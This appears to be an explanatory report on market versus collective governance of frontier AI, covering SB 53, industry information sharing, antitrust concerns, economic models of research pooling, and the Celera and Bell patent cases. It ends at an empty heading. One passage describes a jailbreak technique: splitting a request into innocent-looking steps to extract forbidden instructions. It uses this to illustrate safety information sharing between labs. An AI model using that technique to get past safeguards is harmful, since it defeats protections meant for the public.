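# Market and Collective Governance of Frontier AI: Effects on Innovation, Safety and the Sharing of Information

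## What do market and collective governance of frontier AI mean?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions in science or law and operate a computer, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did one narrow job, such as ranking search results. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, compete to build these models. Company executives, lawyers, researchers and officials disagree about how much this competition should determine what the companies build, how quickly and with what precautions, and how much developers or states should decide these matters together.

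Frontier AI is awkward to define in law because the frontier keeps moving. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use a relative definition: AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025 (SB 53) instead uses a fixed threshold, covering general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) counts towards the total, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a threshold that covers only the leaders today will soon cover smaller firms that may lack the means to comply. He would rather have the law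 cover the leading companies than particular models.

In this field, a laboratory is a company or institute that trains frontier models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Few laboratories exist because entry is so expensive. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

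Ball describes governance as setting rules for the use of systems and resources, enforcing them and settling disputes. Private parties can do much of this, so governance is wider than government. Under *market governance*, each laboratory decides for itself what to build, how thoroughly to test it and when to release it. Customers, investors and rivals reward or punish its choices, courts can make it pay for harm, and it must follow the same general laws as any other company. Under *collective governance*, developers or states make some of these decisions jointly. They may agree on rules, the pace of development, the information they exchange or the resources they use.

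### From rivalry to a single project

Few people defend either arrangement in its pure form, and several others lie between them.

In unregulated rivalry, laboratories compete without AI-specific laws. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer has argued for something close to this under the name "permissionless innovation". *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) summarises his view as one in which government would enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards, and do little else. The United States came close to unregulated rivalry for most of 2025, after the federal government had rescinded an executive order on AI safety and before California enacted SB 53.

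With SB 53, California imposed legal duties on AI laboratories, which still compete and make their decisions separately. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and the act also creates a channel for reporting critical incidents and protects whistleblowers. Each company writes its own framework, so two rivals can obey the law while taking quite different precautions.

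Rivals begin to act jointly when they sign an agreement to share information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, signed one in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six companies in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share what they learn about certain dangers but remain free to build and sell what they like.

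A common standards body goes further, because its members accept rules. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said that the largest AI companies were working on one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Their template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation run by the American securities industry, which sets rules for brokers and can discipline them. The new body would reportedly be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). People familiar with the plan told The Information that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

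In a research joint venture, competitors conduct or fund research together while still competing in products. European carmakers cooperated in roughly this way on technology to cut exhaust emissions, but the case ended badly for them, and the section on cartels below returns to it. Project Glasswing, a consortium whose members use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure, is a partial counterpart in AI. Its members share sensitive technical information, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, but the model belongs to Anthropic and is not a joint product.

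A single joint project would replace the rival developers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has proposed that the United States government run one and bar private companies from the most advanced work. That would end the rivalry among American developers, but competition between countries would stay the same or intensify.

These arrangements can coexist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, exchange warnings through the Forum and are planning a standards body together. The current disagreement is mostly about how much further along this range the industry should go.

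### State regulation, open release and cartels

State regulation and collective governance overlap but are not the same. SB 53 imposes rules on each developer, which can comply without consulting the others. The planned standards authority would have joint rules but no government involvement. Ball proposes a mixture, in which government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers who meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could opt in, and those who did would gain protection from liability when users misuse their models. The certifying bodies would compete with one another, creating a market within the regulatory scheme.

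Open release means publishing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It resembles pooling in that it spreads the benefits of research widely, but a single laboratory decides on it for its own reasons, and the rivals who benefit owe nothing in return. As Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall the model afterwards and users can remove its safeguards more easily, which makes any kind of joint control harder.

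The cartel is the hardest of these to tell apart from collective governance. A cartel is an agreement among competitors that raises their profits at their customers' expense, and like collective governance, it works by restricting what its members do. This similarity became a legal issue in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow capability development deliberately and the heads of rival laboratories publicly agreed. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying subscribers sued the companies, claiming that a joint slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. They accept that a laboratory may slow down by itself, and according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI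 and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who observes that antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. But David Lawrence, formerly policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output. It seems more useful to ask who loses and who gains. If laboratories jointly hold back a model until testers have checked it, customers wait some months longer, and people who never bought the product are safer. The carmakers, by contrast, agreed not to clean their exhausts beyond the legal minimum. This saved them money and left the public with dirtier air, and the European Commission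 fined them about $1 billion.

Many real cases will be less clear than either of these. As aicentral notes, a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model reaches the market.

### A choice between careful and fast

The economic argument for joint decisions starts from the *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision. When someone uses a model to make fake intimate images, an example from Bengio and colleagues, the victim bears a cost that the laboratory does not. Benefits can also fall on outsiders. A published method for detecting dangerous behaviour in models is a *public good*, because everyone can use it at once and its inventor cannot easily exclude anyone. Each laboratory would therefore prefer that a rival pay for it. A *collective-action problem* arises when each party makes a sensible choice for itself, but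 all of them end up with a result they like less than another they could have had.

An example with two laboratories, A and B, and invented numbers is enough to show this. Each laboratory can be careful (test at length and release later) or fast. The market is worth 8 units. If both make the same choice, they get 4 each; if only one goes fast, it gets 7 and the other gets 1. Each laboratory that goes fast also causes 6 units of expected damage through accidents and misuse. Of these, 2 fall on the laboratory itself, 2 on its rival (for example, because customers lose trust in the whole industry) and 2 on the public.

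| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 4, B 4, public 0 | A −1, B 5, public −2 |
| **A is fast** | A 5, B −1, public −2 | A 0, B 0, public −4 |

A does better by going fast whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if B is careful, and 0 instead of −1 if B is fast. B's payoffs are the same, so both go fast and get 0, although both would have got 4 by being careful. Economists call it a race to the bottom when each competitor lowers its safety effort because the others might, and all end up worse off.

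A binding agreement to be careful would solve the problem, but market mechanisms might too. Suppose courts made a laboratory pay for all the damage it causes. Going fast against a careful rival would then bring 7 − 6 = 1, while being careful would bring 4. Going fast against a fast rival would bring 4 − 6 = −2, while a careful laboratory, compensated for its losses, would keep 1. Being careful would then be the better choice in both cases, even without an agreement. Customers could have the same effect by refusing to switch to the hastier laboratory, which would then bear its share of the damage and win no extra sales. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, relies on this when he argues, in Clubic's account, that people will never buy a dangerous product.

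It is uncertain whether courts can assign liability for harms caused by AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that lawyers may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that developers, application builders and users share responsibility for it.

Agreements between laboratories can deal with the harm laboratories do to one another, but not with harm to everyone else. If all 6 units of damage in the example fell on the public, the laboratories would earn 4 each whether both were careful or both were fast, and neither would have a financial reason to bargain for care. Dealing with that harm requires either giving the public a part in the bargain or passing a law.

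### Capability know-how and safety information

Whether rivals can sensibly share knowledge depends on the kind of knowledge. *Capability know-how*, such as training methods, data recipes and architectures, helps someone build a more capable model. *Safety information* concerns dangers and remedies, such as incidents, vulnerabilities, test results and safeguards. A laboratory usually loses much less by sharing a warning than by sharing capability know-how, which gives away its lead, possibly to a less careful competitor.

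The Forum's agreement is meant for sharing safety information without the know-how. It covers flaws in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping someone make a biological weapon. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve safeguards or design safety tests.

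A jailbreak shows why the limits on use are necessary. Jailbreaking means writing prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions repositories of jailbreaks among what members have exchanged. One laboratory might find that users can extract forbidden instructions by breaking a request into small, innocent-looking steps, and tell a competitor. The competitor can then test its own model for the flaw and train it to refuse, so up to this point the information is plainly about safety.

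The same message, however, shows the competitor where the other company's product is weak. It may also show how to divide a long task so that a model completes it, which is useful for ordinary work. The agreement also lets members generate synthetic training data to close a known safety gap, which draws on their skill at making training data, and laboratories compete on that skill.

The Frontier Model Forum's wording on this point has shifted. Its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, gave the third subject as "capability advances", which is much broader than "capabilities of concern". A rule about how shared information may be used helps, but engineers cannot forget what they have read, and outsiders would struggle to check what they do with it.

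### The two theses

Supporters of market governance hold that competition, corrected by ordinary law, gives the best mix of progress and safety. Winter and Bullock, who only partly agree, present the historical argument that governments have often regulated new technologies badly. Heavy rules on nuclear power, for example, arguably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap, clean energy would have prevented. The plaintiffs suing the laboratories are also concerned about accountability, and do not want private agreements among the most powerful companies to determine how AI is kept safe.

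Supporters of collective governance answer that caution slows a company down, and that a less cautious rival will use the delay to take its customers. In July 2026, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Ordinary law may also arrive late, since models improve from month to month and major legislation usually takes years. Hardly anyone would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to private buyers and sellers, and Winter and Bullock suspect that people who trust the market to govern AI tend to have an unspoken doubt that the technology will become very powerful.

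The two camps disagree about the speed of AI development, though collective governance would not necessarily slow it. Competition makes companies hurry, which the plaintiffs count as a gain for consumers, but it also leads companies to duplicate one another's work. Aschenbrenner's joint project, with trillions of dollars behind it, would hardly slow development. The camps also disagree about direction. A joint body could fund work that companies neglect because no customer will pay for it, but it could also misjudge what people need.

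The disagreement about safety is over the size of the numbers in the table, above all whether buyers and courts punish haste severely enough that laboratories do better by taking care. The disagreement about disclosure is over what laboratories will reveal. Bengio and colleagues find that laboratories keep much of what they know about the data they used, problems in development and internal test results undisclosed. Joint arrangements could lead them to share some of this information, but the Forum itself warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage.

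Concentration of power worries people on both sides. Ball notes that one can question whether any group should have absolute control over developing something so powerful, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, has accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using safety as a pretext to build a cartel. But rivalry among companies that can afford billion-dollar training runs also concentrates power. A few models already underpin services in health care, finance and education, and a fault in one can spread to every service that depends on it.

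## Does rivalry or pooled research produce more innovation in theory?

A company's incentive to innovate is the difference between what it would earn with an invention and what it would earn without it. Economists have disagreed since the 1940s about whether competition widens or narrows that difference. In separate work, economists have studied whether rivals would invent more if they did their research together. The models' conclusions differ, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how much of one company's research leaks to the others and what the companies are competing for.

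### Monopolists and their existing profits

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than an independent inventor who sells to a competitive industry. He considered inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. As a hypothetical example, suppose each unit costs 8 to make and buyers take 12 − p units at price p. A monopolist would charge 10, sell 2 units and earn 4. If an invention cut the unit cost to 6, the monopolist would charge 9, sell 3 units and earn 9, so the invention is worth 5 to it.

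In a competitive industry the price would be 8, and producers would sell 4 units. An inventor could charge them a royalty of 2 per unit and earn 8. If the royalty were higher, they would go back to the old method. The monopolist gains less, partly because the new profit replaces profit it already had (the replacement effect) and partly because it sells fewer units, so the lower cost saves it less. The relative gap is smaller for larger inventions. If the cost fell to 2, the inventor would earn 25 and the monopolist would gain 21.

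Arrow used "monopolist" to mean a company that newcomers cannot challenge, and he treated a temporary lead as closer to competition, so today's leading laboratories do not fit his definition. His argument applies more to a single joint project without rivals, at least if the project seeks profit, because it would have an existing model to protect and nobody threatening to replace it.

The argument is also weaker for new products than for cheaper ways of making old ones. *Product Innovation Incentives* compares a monopolist that sells both the old and new products with an innovator that competes with the old product's seller. The monopolist has the greater incentive to innovate if the new product is better. New frontier models are usually meant to be better than the ones they replace, so this exception could matter a good deal.

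Joseph Schumpeter had argued the opposite two decades before Arrow. He claimed that large companies with some market power can pay for research out of their profits and expect to keep enough of the returns to make it worthwhile. Arrow accepted part of this. Insurers will not cover the risk of research, because researchers who are paid for failing have less reason to succeed. But a corporation with many projects, each small compared with its revenue, can insure itself. Because a leading AI model costs so much to develop, Google can do this more easily than a company with no other business.

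*Power Couple?* (2026) models AI growth and energy investment with two developers that choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. Its result is Schumpeterian because competition makes revenue grow more slowly as capability rises, which gives a dominant developer a stronger incentive to expand its computing power than two competing developers have. A small enough market supports only one developer.

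### Close rivals and distant followers

Arrow could be right about some companies and Schumpeter about others. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes companies that are level with their rivals from companies that have fallen behind. Suppose that a leader earns 10, its follower earns nothing and two level companies earn 4 each. Pulling ahead is then worth 6 and catching up is worth 4. If competition becomes so fierce that level companies earn nothing, pulling ahead is worth 10, but catching up brings no immediate gain. More competition therefore encourages level companies to innovate to escape it, but discourages followers from innovating.

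The balance between these effects changes as competition increases. When competition is weak, level companies have little reason to innovate and tend to stay level, so a little more competition increases innovation. When competition is strong, one company soon pulls ahead and the industry spends most of its time with a leader and a discouraged follower, so further competition reduces innovation. A graph of innovation against competition is therefore shaped like an upside-down U.

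Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 companies listed in London, across 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by citations from later patents, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition up to roughly the level of the median industry and then fell. Since successful innovation can reduce competition, they also looked at changes in competition caused by outside events, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market, and found a similar curve. The shape also appeared when they used research spending in place of patents, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

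The leading AI laboratories are close in capability. In July 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published a count of lead changes on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models then led in turn up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each, and none led for as long as 100 days.

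This count overstates how often one laboratory overtook another, because it includes cases where OpenAI overtook itself, as when o1 displaced o1-mini and GPT-5 displaced o3-pro. Epoch AI also counted any increase, however small, as a change of lead. In the same data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with uncertainty ranges more than ten points wide.

The gap is also small on other measures. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with a score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported results from a site where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on the site's chess-style rating. With that gap, voters would prefer the first company's model to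 the fourth's about 53 per cent of the time.

These figures cover models that outsiders can test. Laboratories may have better ones internally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of AI races, allows for this by assuming that capabilities become visible and profitable only after a lag.

Frontier AI therefore looks like one of the level industries, for which Aghion and colleagues found more innovation at every degree of competition and a steeper curve. In their model, innovation also peaks at a stronger level of competition when followers can copy easily. Followers in AI do catch up quickly. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, although this does not show how much they copied. If the comparison holds, less rivalry would probably slow innovation among the leaders.

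However, the British industries, which included steel, textiles and brewing, are not a close comparison. In the economic model, a leader stops innovating once it is a step ahead, because its follower would automatically learn the previous step, whereas OpenAI has repeatedly replaced its own best AI model. The economic model also predicts that strong competition widens the gap between leaders and followers, but Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found the frontier becoming more crowded. They suggest that further improvement gets harder for those ahead, which lets others catch up.

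### Several laboratories, one discovery

More research is not always better, since several companies may pay for the same discovery. Glenn Loury (1979) and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) studied this problem with models of patent races. In Loury's model, the first company to invent something takes the whole prize. Each company that joins reduces the others' chances of winning but has no reason to care about their loss. The invention arrives sooner, but too many companies enter and together spend too much.

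Suppose an invention is worth 100 and each laboratory can spend 20 on a project that has a 50 per cent chance of success, independent of the other projects. If several projects succeed, each is equally likely to have been first.

| Laboratories | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected value minus total cost | Expected profit per laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 75% | 35 | 17.5 |
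| 3 | 87.5% | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 13.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 96.9% | −3.1 | −0.6 |

A second laboratory is worth adding because it may succeed where the first fails. A third adds 12.5 in expected value and costs 20, but it enters anyway because most of what it expects to win would otherwise have gone to the first two. A fourth enters for the same reason. A joint body would run only two projects and save the cost of the other two.

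This conclusion assumes that the winner captures the invention's full value. If the invention were worth 400 to society and the winner still received 100, the fourth project would add 25 in expected value and be worth its cost. Arrow thought that inventors usually capture much less than the full value, especially in basic research, so what looks like excessive entry may partly make up for that shortfall.

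Economists also disagree about whether a company spends more or less on research when it has more rivals. In Loury's model, where each company pays for its research once at the start, it spends less. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) treated research as a running cost that stops when somebody wins, and found that each company spends more.

Laboratories do similar work in parallel. In Epoch AI's data, three Chinese laboratories released open-weight models within seven weeks at the end of 2025: Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7. Each took an estimated 4.2 to 4.4 × 10^24 computing operations to train, and their scores were within three points of each other. A single training run would have used about a third of the computing, but users would have had one model instead of three.

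*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates the industry-wide waste. In its model, companies compete for a few dominant positions and commit more capital than the technology's social returns justify. They invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or around three times when demand responds less to price. The researchers calibrated the model to company accounts and disclosed deals, but the result depends on their assumption that a few winners take most of the market. Investment in data centres also pays for serving customers as well as for research.

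Parallel projects are most useful when nobody knows which approach will work. Arrow recommended starting with a wide variety of studies, dropping the less promising ones as results came in, and basing each decision on everything anyone had learned. Rivals supply some of the variety but keep their results to themselves. A single project could use all the results but might settle on one approach too soon. A possible middle course is for separate teams to share what they find.

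C. J. Hitch of the RAND Corporation, in a comment printed with Arrow's paper, described what the US Air Force lost by ending competition early. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense and the military tested them against one another. Development later became so expensive that the military usually chose a winner from drawings. Companies then had a reason to promise too much, and the winner no longer had a competitor.

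### Two companies that pool their research

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, compared separate and joint research directly. Two companies make the same product. If they produce Q units in total, buyers pay a price of a − bQ. Each unit costs A to make before any research. A company that does an amount x of research lowers its own unit cost by x and its rival's by βx, where β is the *spillover*, the share of the benefit that reaches the rival without payment. Research costs γx²/2, so each further reduction is more expensive than the last.

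The companies first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Working backwards from the second choice, company i produces

q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b,

where x_i is its own research and x_j is its rival's. If each company then chooses its research to maximise its own profit, both choose

x = (2 − β)(a − A) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they choose research jointly to maximise their combined profit, but still compete in selling the product, each does

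x = (1 + β)(a − A) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

The table shows the results for a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 4. It includes two more cases from the same paper, one where companies also collude on output and one with the amount of research that would be best for society, including customers.

| Spillover β | Separate research | Joint research | Joint research and collusion on output | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
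| 0 | 1.25 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 3.78 |

Separate companies do about twice as much research as cooperating ones when there is no spillover, but about 40 per cent less when the spillover is 0.8.

The order changes at β = 0.5 because of the term (2β − 1)x_j in the formula for output. Each unit of a rival's research lowers a company's own cost by β, which counts double, but it also lowers the rival's cost by 1, which lets the rival expand at the company's expense. Separate companies ignore the effect of their research on each other, whereas cooperating companies take it into account. Cooperating companies therefore do less research than separate ones when β is below 0.5, because the net effect is harmful, and more when β is above 0.5, because it is beneficial. At exactly 0.5 the effects cancel out.

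Customers benefit when the companies do more research, as long as the companies still compete in the market. At β = 0.8, joint research raises total output from 7.6 to 8.1 units. If the companies also collude on output, they do even more research, because they keep more of the gains, but they produce only 6.3 units. Research spending alone therefore doesn't show whether cooperation benefits anyone besides the companies.

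Cooperation can also change β. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) noted that companies with integrated laboratories might share their results fully (β = 1). With the numbers above, each company would then do 1.43 units of research and benefit from all of its partner's, so unit costs would fall by 2.86, compared with 1.25 for separate companies that leak nothing. Low spillovers therefore favour separate research only if the partners would still withhold results from each other.

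### How well the model fits AI

The best value of β for frontier AI is uncertain and probably varies with the type of work. The erratum suggests that general, early-stage research leaks more than product development, which would favour pooling that research and keeping product development separate. Knowledge can also leak after release through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) describes how a smaller company can use distillation to undercut the original developer, although users may get better models as a result.

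Companies can do joint and separate research at the same time. In *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, what they learn from one helps with the other, and joint research makes up between 20 and 80 per cent of the total. The joint share rises with spillovers.

The original model leaves out several things that matter in AI. In the model, research always succeeds, so there is no benefit from trying two approaches. The companies' findings never overlap, so sharing them always adds something, whereas real companies may learn much the same lessons from three similar training runs. No new companies can enter the market, but in practice a joint agreement among the leaders could keep newcomers out, or newcomers could benefit from it without contributing.

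More expensive computing power (a higher γ) lowers research under both arrangements, but the crossing point stays at 0.5, so the same arrangement still produces more research. However, the quadratic cost ignores the minimum size of a frontier training run. Pooling would have a further advantage if some experiments were too large for any one laboratory to afford.

Combining computing power may bring only modest benefits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes, rather than estimates, that progress at a given level of capability rises with the square root of the computing power used for research. In his main scenario, a laboratory takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan does not calculate the effect of a merger, but his formula implies that tripling the computing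 power would shorten this to about 12.5 months. This calculation leaves out any benefit from sharing ideas.

### Being first or being better

Unlike the companies in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, the laboratories in Gan's race to win a commercial prize. Going faster also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt them all. In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to finish, and a common rule on how much computing power each puts into research would lengthen this to 69 months.

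Gan took the 18-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that his laboratories would race at that speed. The 69-month pace would be best for the laboratories themselves, leaving out what customers would gain from having better models sooner. The comparison illustrates how strongly a contest could speed up research, but not which pace is better for society.

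Sharing has opposite effects in the two models. When d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's companies share everything and decide together, they do more research, because lower costs let both sell more. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, all would slow to the coordinated pace even without an agreement. None could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry, and each would bear the full risk that its own research added. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because laboratories publish late and withhold some findings.

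Mergers could also either speed up or slow down development. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that more resources per company always bring forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence, which suggests that a few large laboratories might be faster than many small ones. But according to Gan's summary of their work, dividing a fixed amount of resources among more companies also leads them to put a larger share into speed.

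The racing models fit AI if the winner takes most of the market, but so far the evidence for this is weak. The typical lead lasts weeks, and Raman and colleagues found usage spreading across more developers on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. However, OpenRouter is only one part of the market, and laboratories may be racing for a larger prize that they expect later. For example, the first to automate its own research might stay ahead permanently. A laboratory that believes this will hurry and be reluctant to share, even if being first is worth little today.

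## How did rivalry and pooling affect innovation in other technologies?

Economists can rarely observe the same technology with and without pooling. Companies that choose to share their research may differ in other ways from those that do not, and governments tend to step in when an industry is unusually promising or in trouble. The most informative studies rely on an accident of law or timing, such as a court settlement that opened one company's patents and left similar patents closed. The cases also combine sharing results, sharing the cost of research and agreeing not to compete, so the effects are hard to separate, though a company can do any one of these without the others.

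### Two ways to release the human genome

In the late 1990s, two projects sequenced the human genome under opposite rules for sharing data. The public Human Genome Project, a consortium of research centres, began in 1990. From 1996 its members had to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. Celera, a company led by Craig Venter, began sequencing in 1999 and disclosed a draft genome in 2001. Celera controlled the use of its sequenced genes by contract until the public project had sequenced the same genes, which took up to two years.

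The contract terms were fairly mild. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research without paying. But users could not pass the data on, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew the same data would be free by 2003.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) examined what scientists and companies later did with these genes. Of the 27,882 genes in the data, 1,682 were at first available only from Celera. Between 2001 and 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, about 3 per cent of the Celera genes had a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others.

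Part of this gap arose because Celera's genes were less promising on average. The public project had deliberately started with some genes of known medical importance, such as the one for Huntington's disease. When Williams allowed for how much scientists had written about each gene before anyone sequenced it, the gap shrank to between 20 and 30 per cent.

She also ran two tests that avoid comparing Celera's genes with more promising ones. In the first, she followed the same genes over time and found about 0.11 more papers per gene per year after the restrictions ended, compared with a sample average of about 0.24. In the second, she compared 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier publications gave no sign that the public project had released the better genes first. Research on each group increased in the year of its release, and the two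 groups soon attracted similar numbers of new papers, but scientists still knew less about the genes released later. The results are consistent with each extra year of restriction causing the loss of a year of research that nobody made up afterwards.

Difficulty in agreeing on licences may explain why this happened. In theory, if a test based on a Celera gene was worth developing, Celera and the developer could have agreed on a licence that left both better off. But Celera may not have known how much the test would cost to develop, which makes it hard to agree on a price. Companies also seem to have negotiated mostly after making a discovery, when they had already spent the money and were in a weak position to bargain. Some may have foreseen this and never started.

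By contrast, Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents had on average no important effect on later research or commercial investment. They linked the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful patent applications to the research and investment that followed. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing patented and unpatented genes would have been misleading here too.

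Both findings can be right, because Celera restricted its data through contracts rather than patents. Customers had to sign a contract before they could work with the data. A patent gives its owner a right to sue, but the application describes the invention publicly, and many researchers may have ignored gene patents. Contracts and control of access may therefore hold back later research more than patents do, though two studies of genes are not enough to establish a general rule.

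Williams also leaves open whether Celera's entry was good overall. The public project had planned to finish in 2005. After Celera announced its plans in May 1998, the project brought the date forward to 2003 and decided to release an early draft, and many observers credited the competition. Celera's restrictions covered about 6 per cent of genes for two years at most, whereas an earlier finish helped research on all of them. If Celera's entry did save two years, the benefit could easily have outweighed the harm from its restrictions. Williams points out that a public body could also have paid Celera a lump sum to release its data, which would have rewarded it for entering the race while avoiding the restrictions.

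### Opening Bell's patents

The Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, owned Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell. In 1949 the US government sued to break the company up for monopolising telephone equipment. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against a breakup. The 1956 settlement, a consent decree, left the company whole but made it license its 7,820 existing patents free to almost anyone. These were 1.3 per cent of all US patents in force. Bell also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

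Because the decree opened the patents without splitting the company, economists can study the effect of access alone. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) matched 4,533 of Bell's patents with about 70,000 patents held by others, from the same year and technical field, that later inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit. A patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions.

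Until 1954 the two groups received similar numbers of citations. Other companies then cited Bell's patents more, until the difference disappeared around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Over five years, the decree increased follow-on inventions by 17 per cent. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 per cent among large, established companies. Bell had previously charged royalties of between 1 and 6 per cent of sales, which does not seem prohibitive, so small companies may have had more trouble obtaining a licence than paying for it.

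Watzinger and colleagues found that the decree did not increase innovation in telecommunications equipment, the market that the government had been worried about. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer, Western Electric, and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A competitor could now use Bell's inventions but had hardly anyone to sell to, whereas in other industries Bell did not control the customers.

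The journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), likewise reports a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) roughly estimates that the additional patents were worth up to $5.8 billion. Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation because patent examiners add some of them and many inventions are never patented. But the total number of patents also rose by 25 per cent in fields where Bell had to open patents, compared with similar fields where it did not. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore thought the lawsuit had allowed an independent semiconductor industry to start.

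Forcing a company to give away its inventions could also discourage it from making more. After the decree, Bell built less on its own patents and moved its research towards telecommunications, although others gained more than Bell lost. But as a regulated monopoly, Bell could charge prices that gave it an approved return on its investments, and the free licences covered only patents it already had. A company in a competitive market that expected to have to give away its future inventions would probably cut its research by more.

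### Sharing the cost of research

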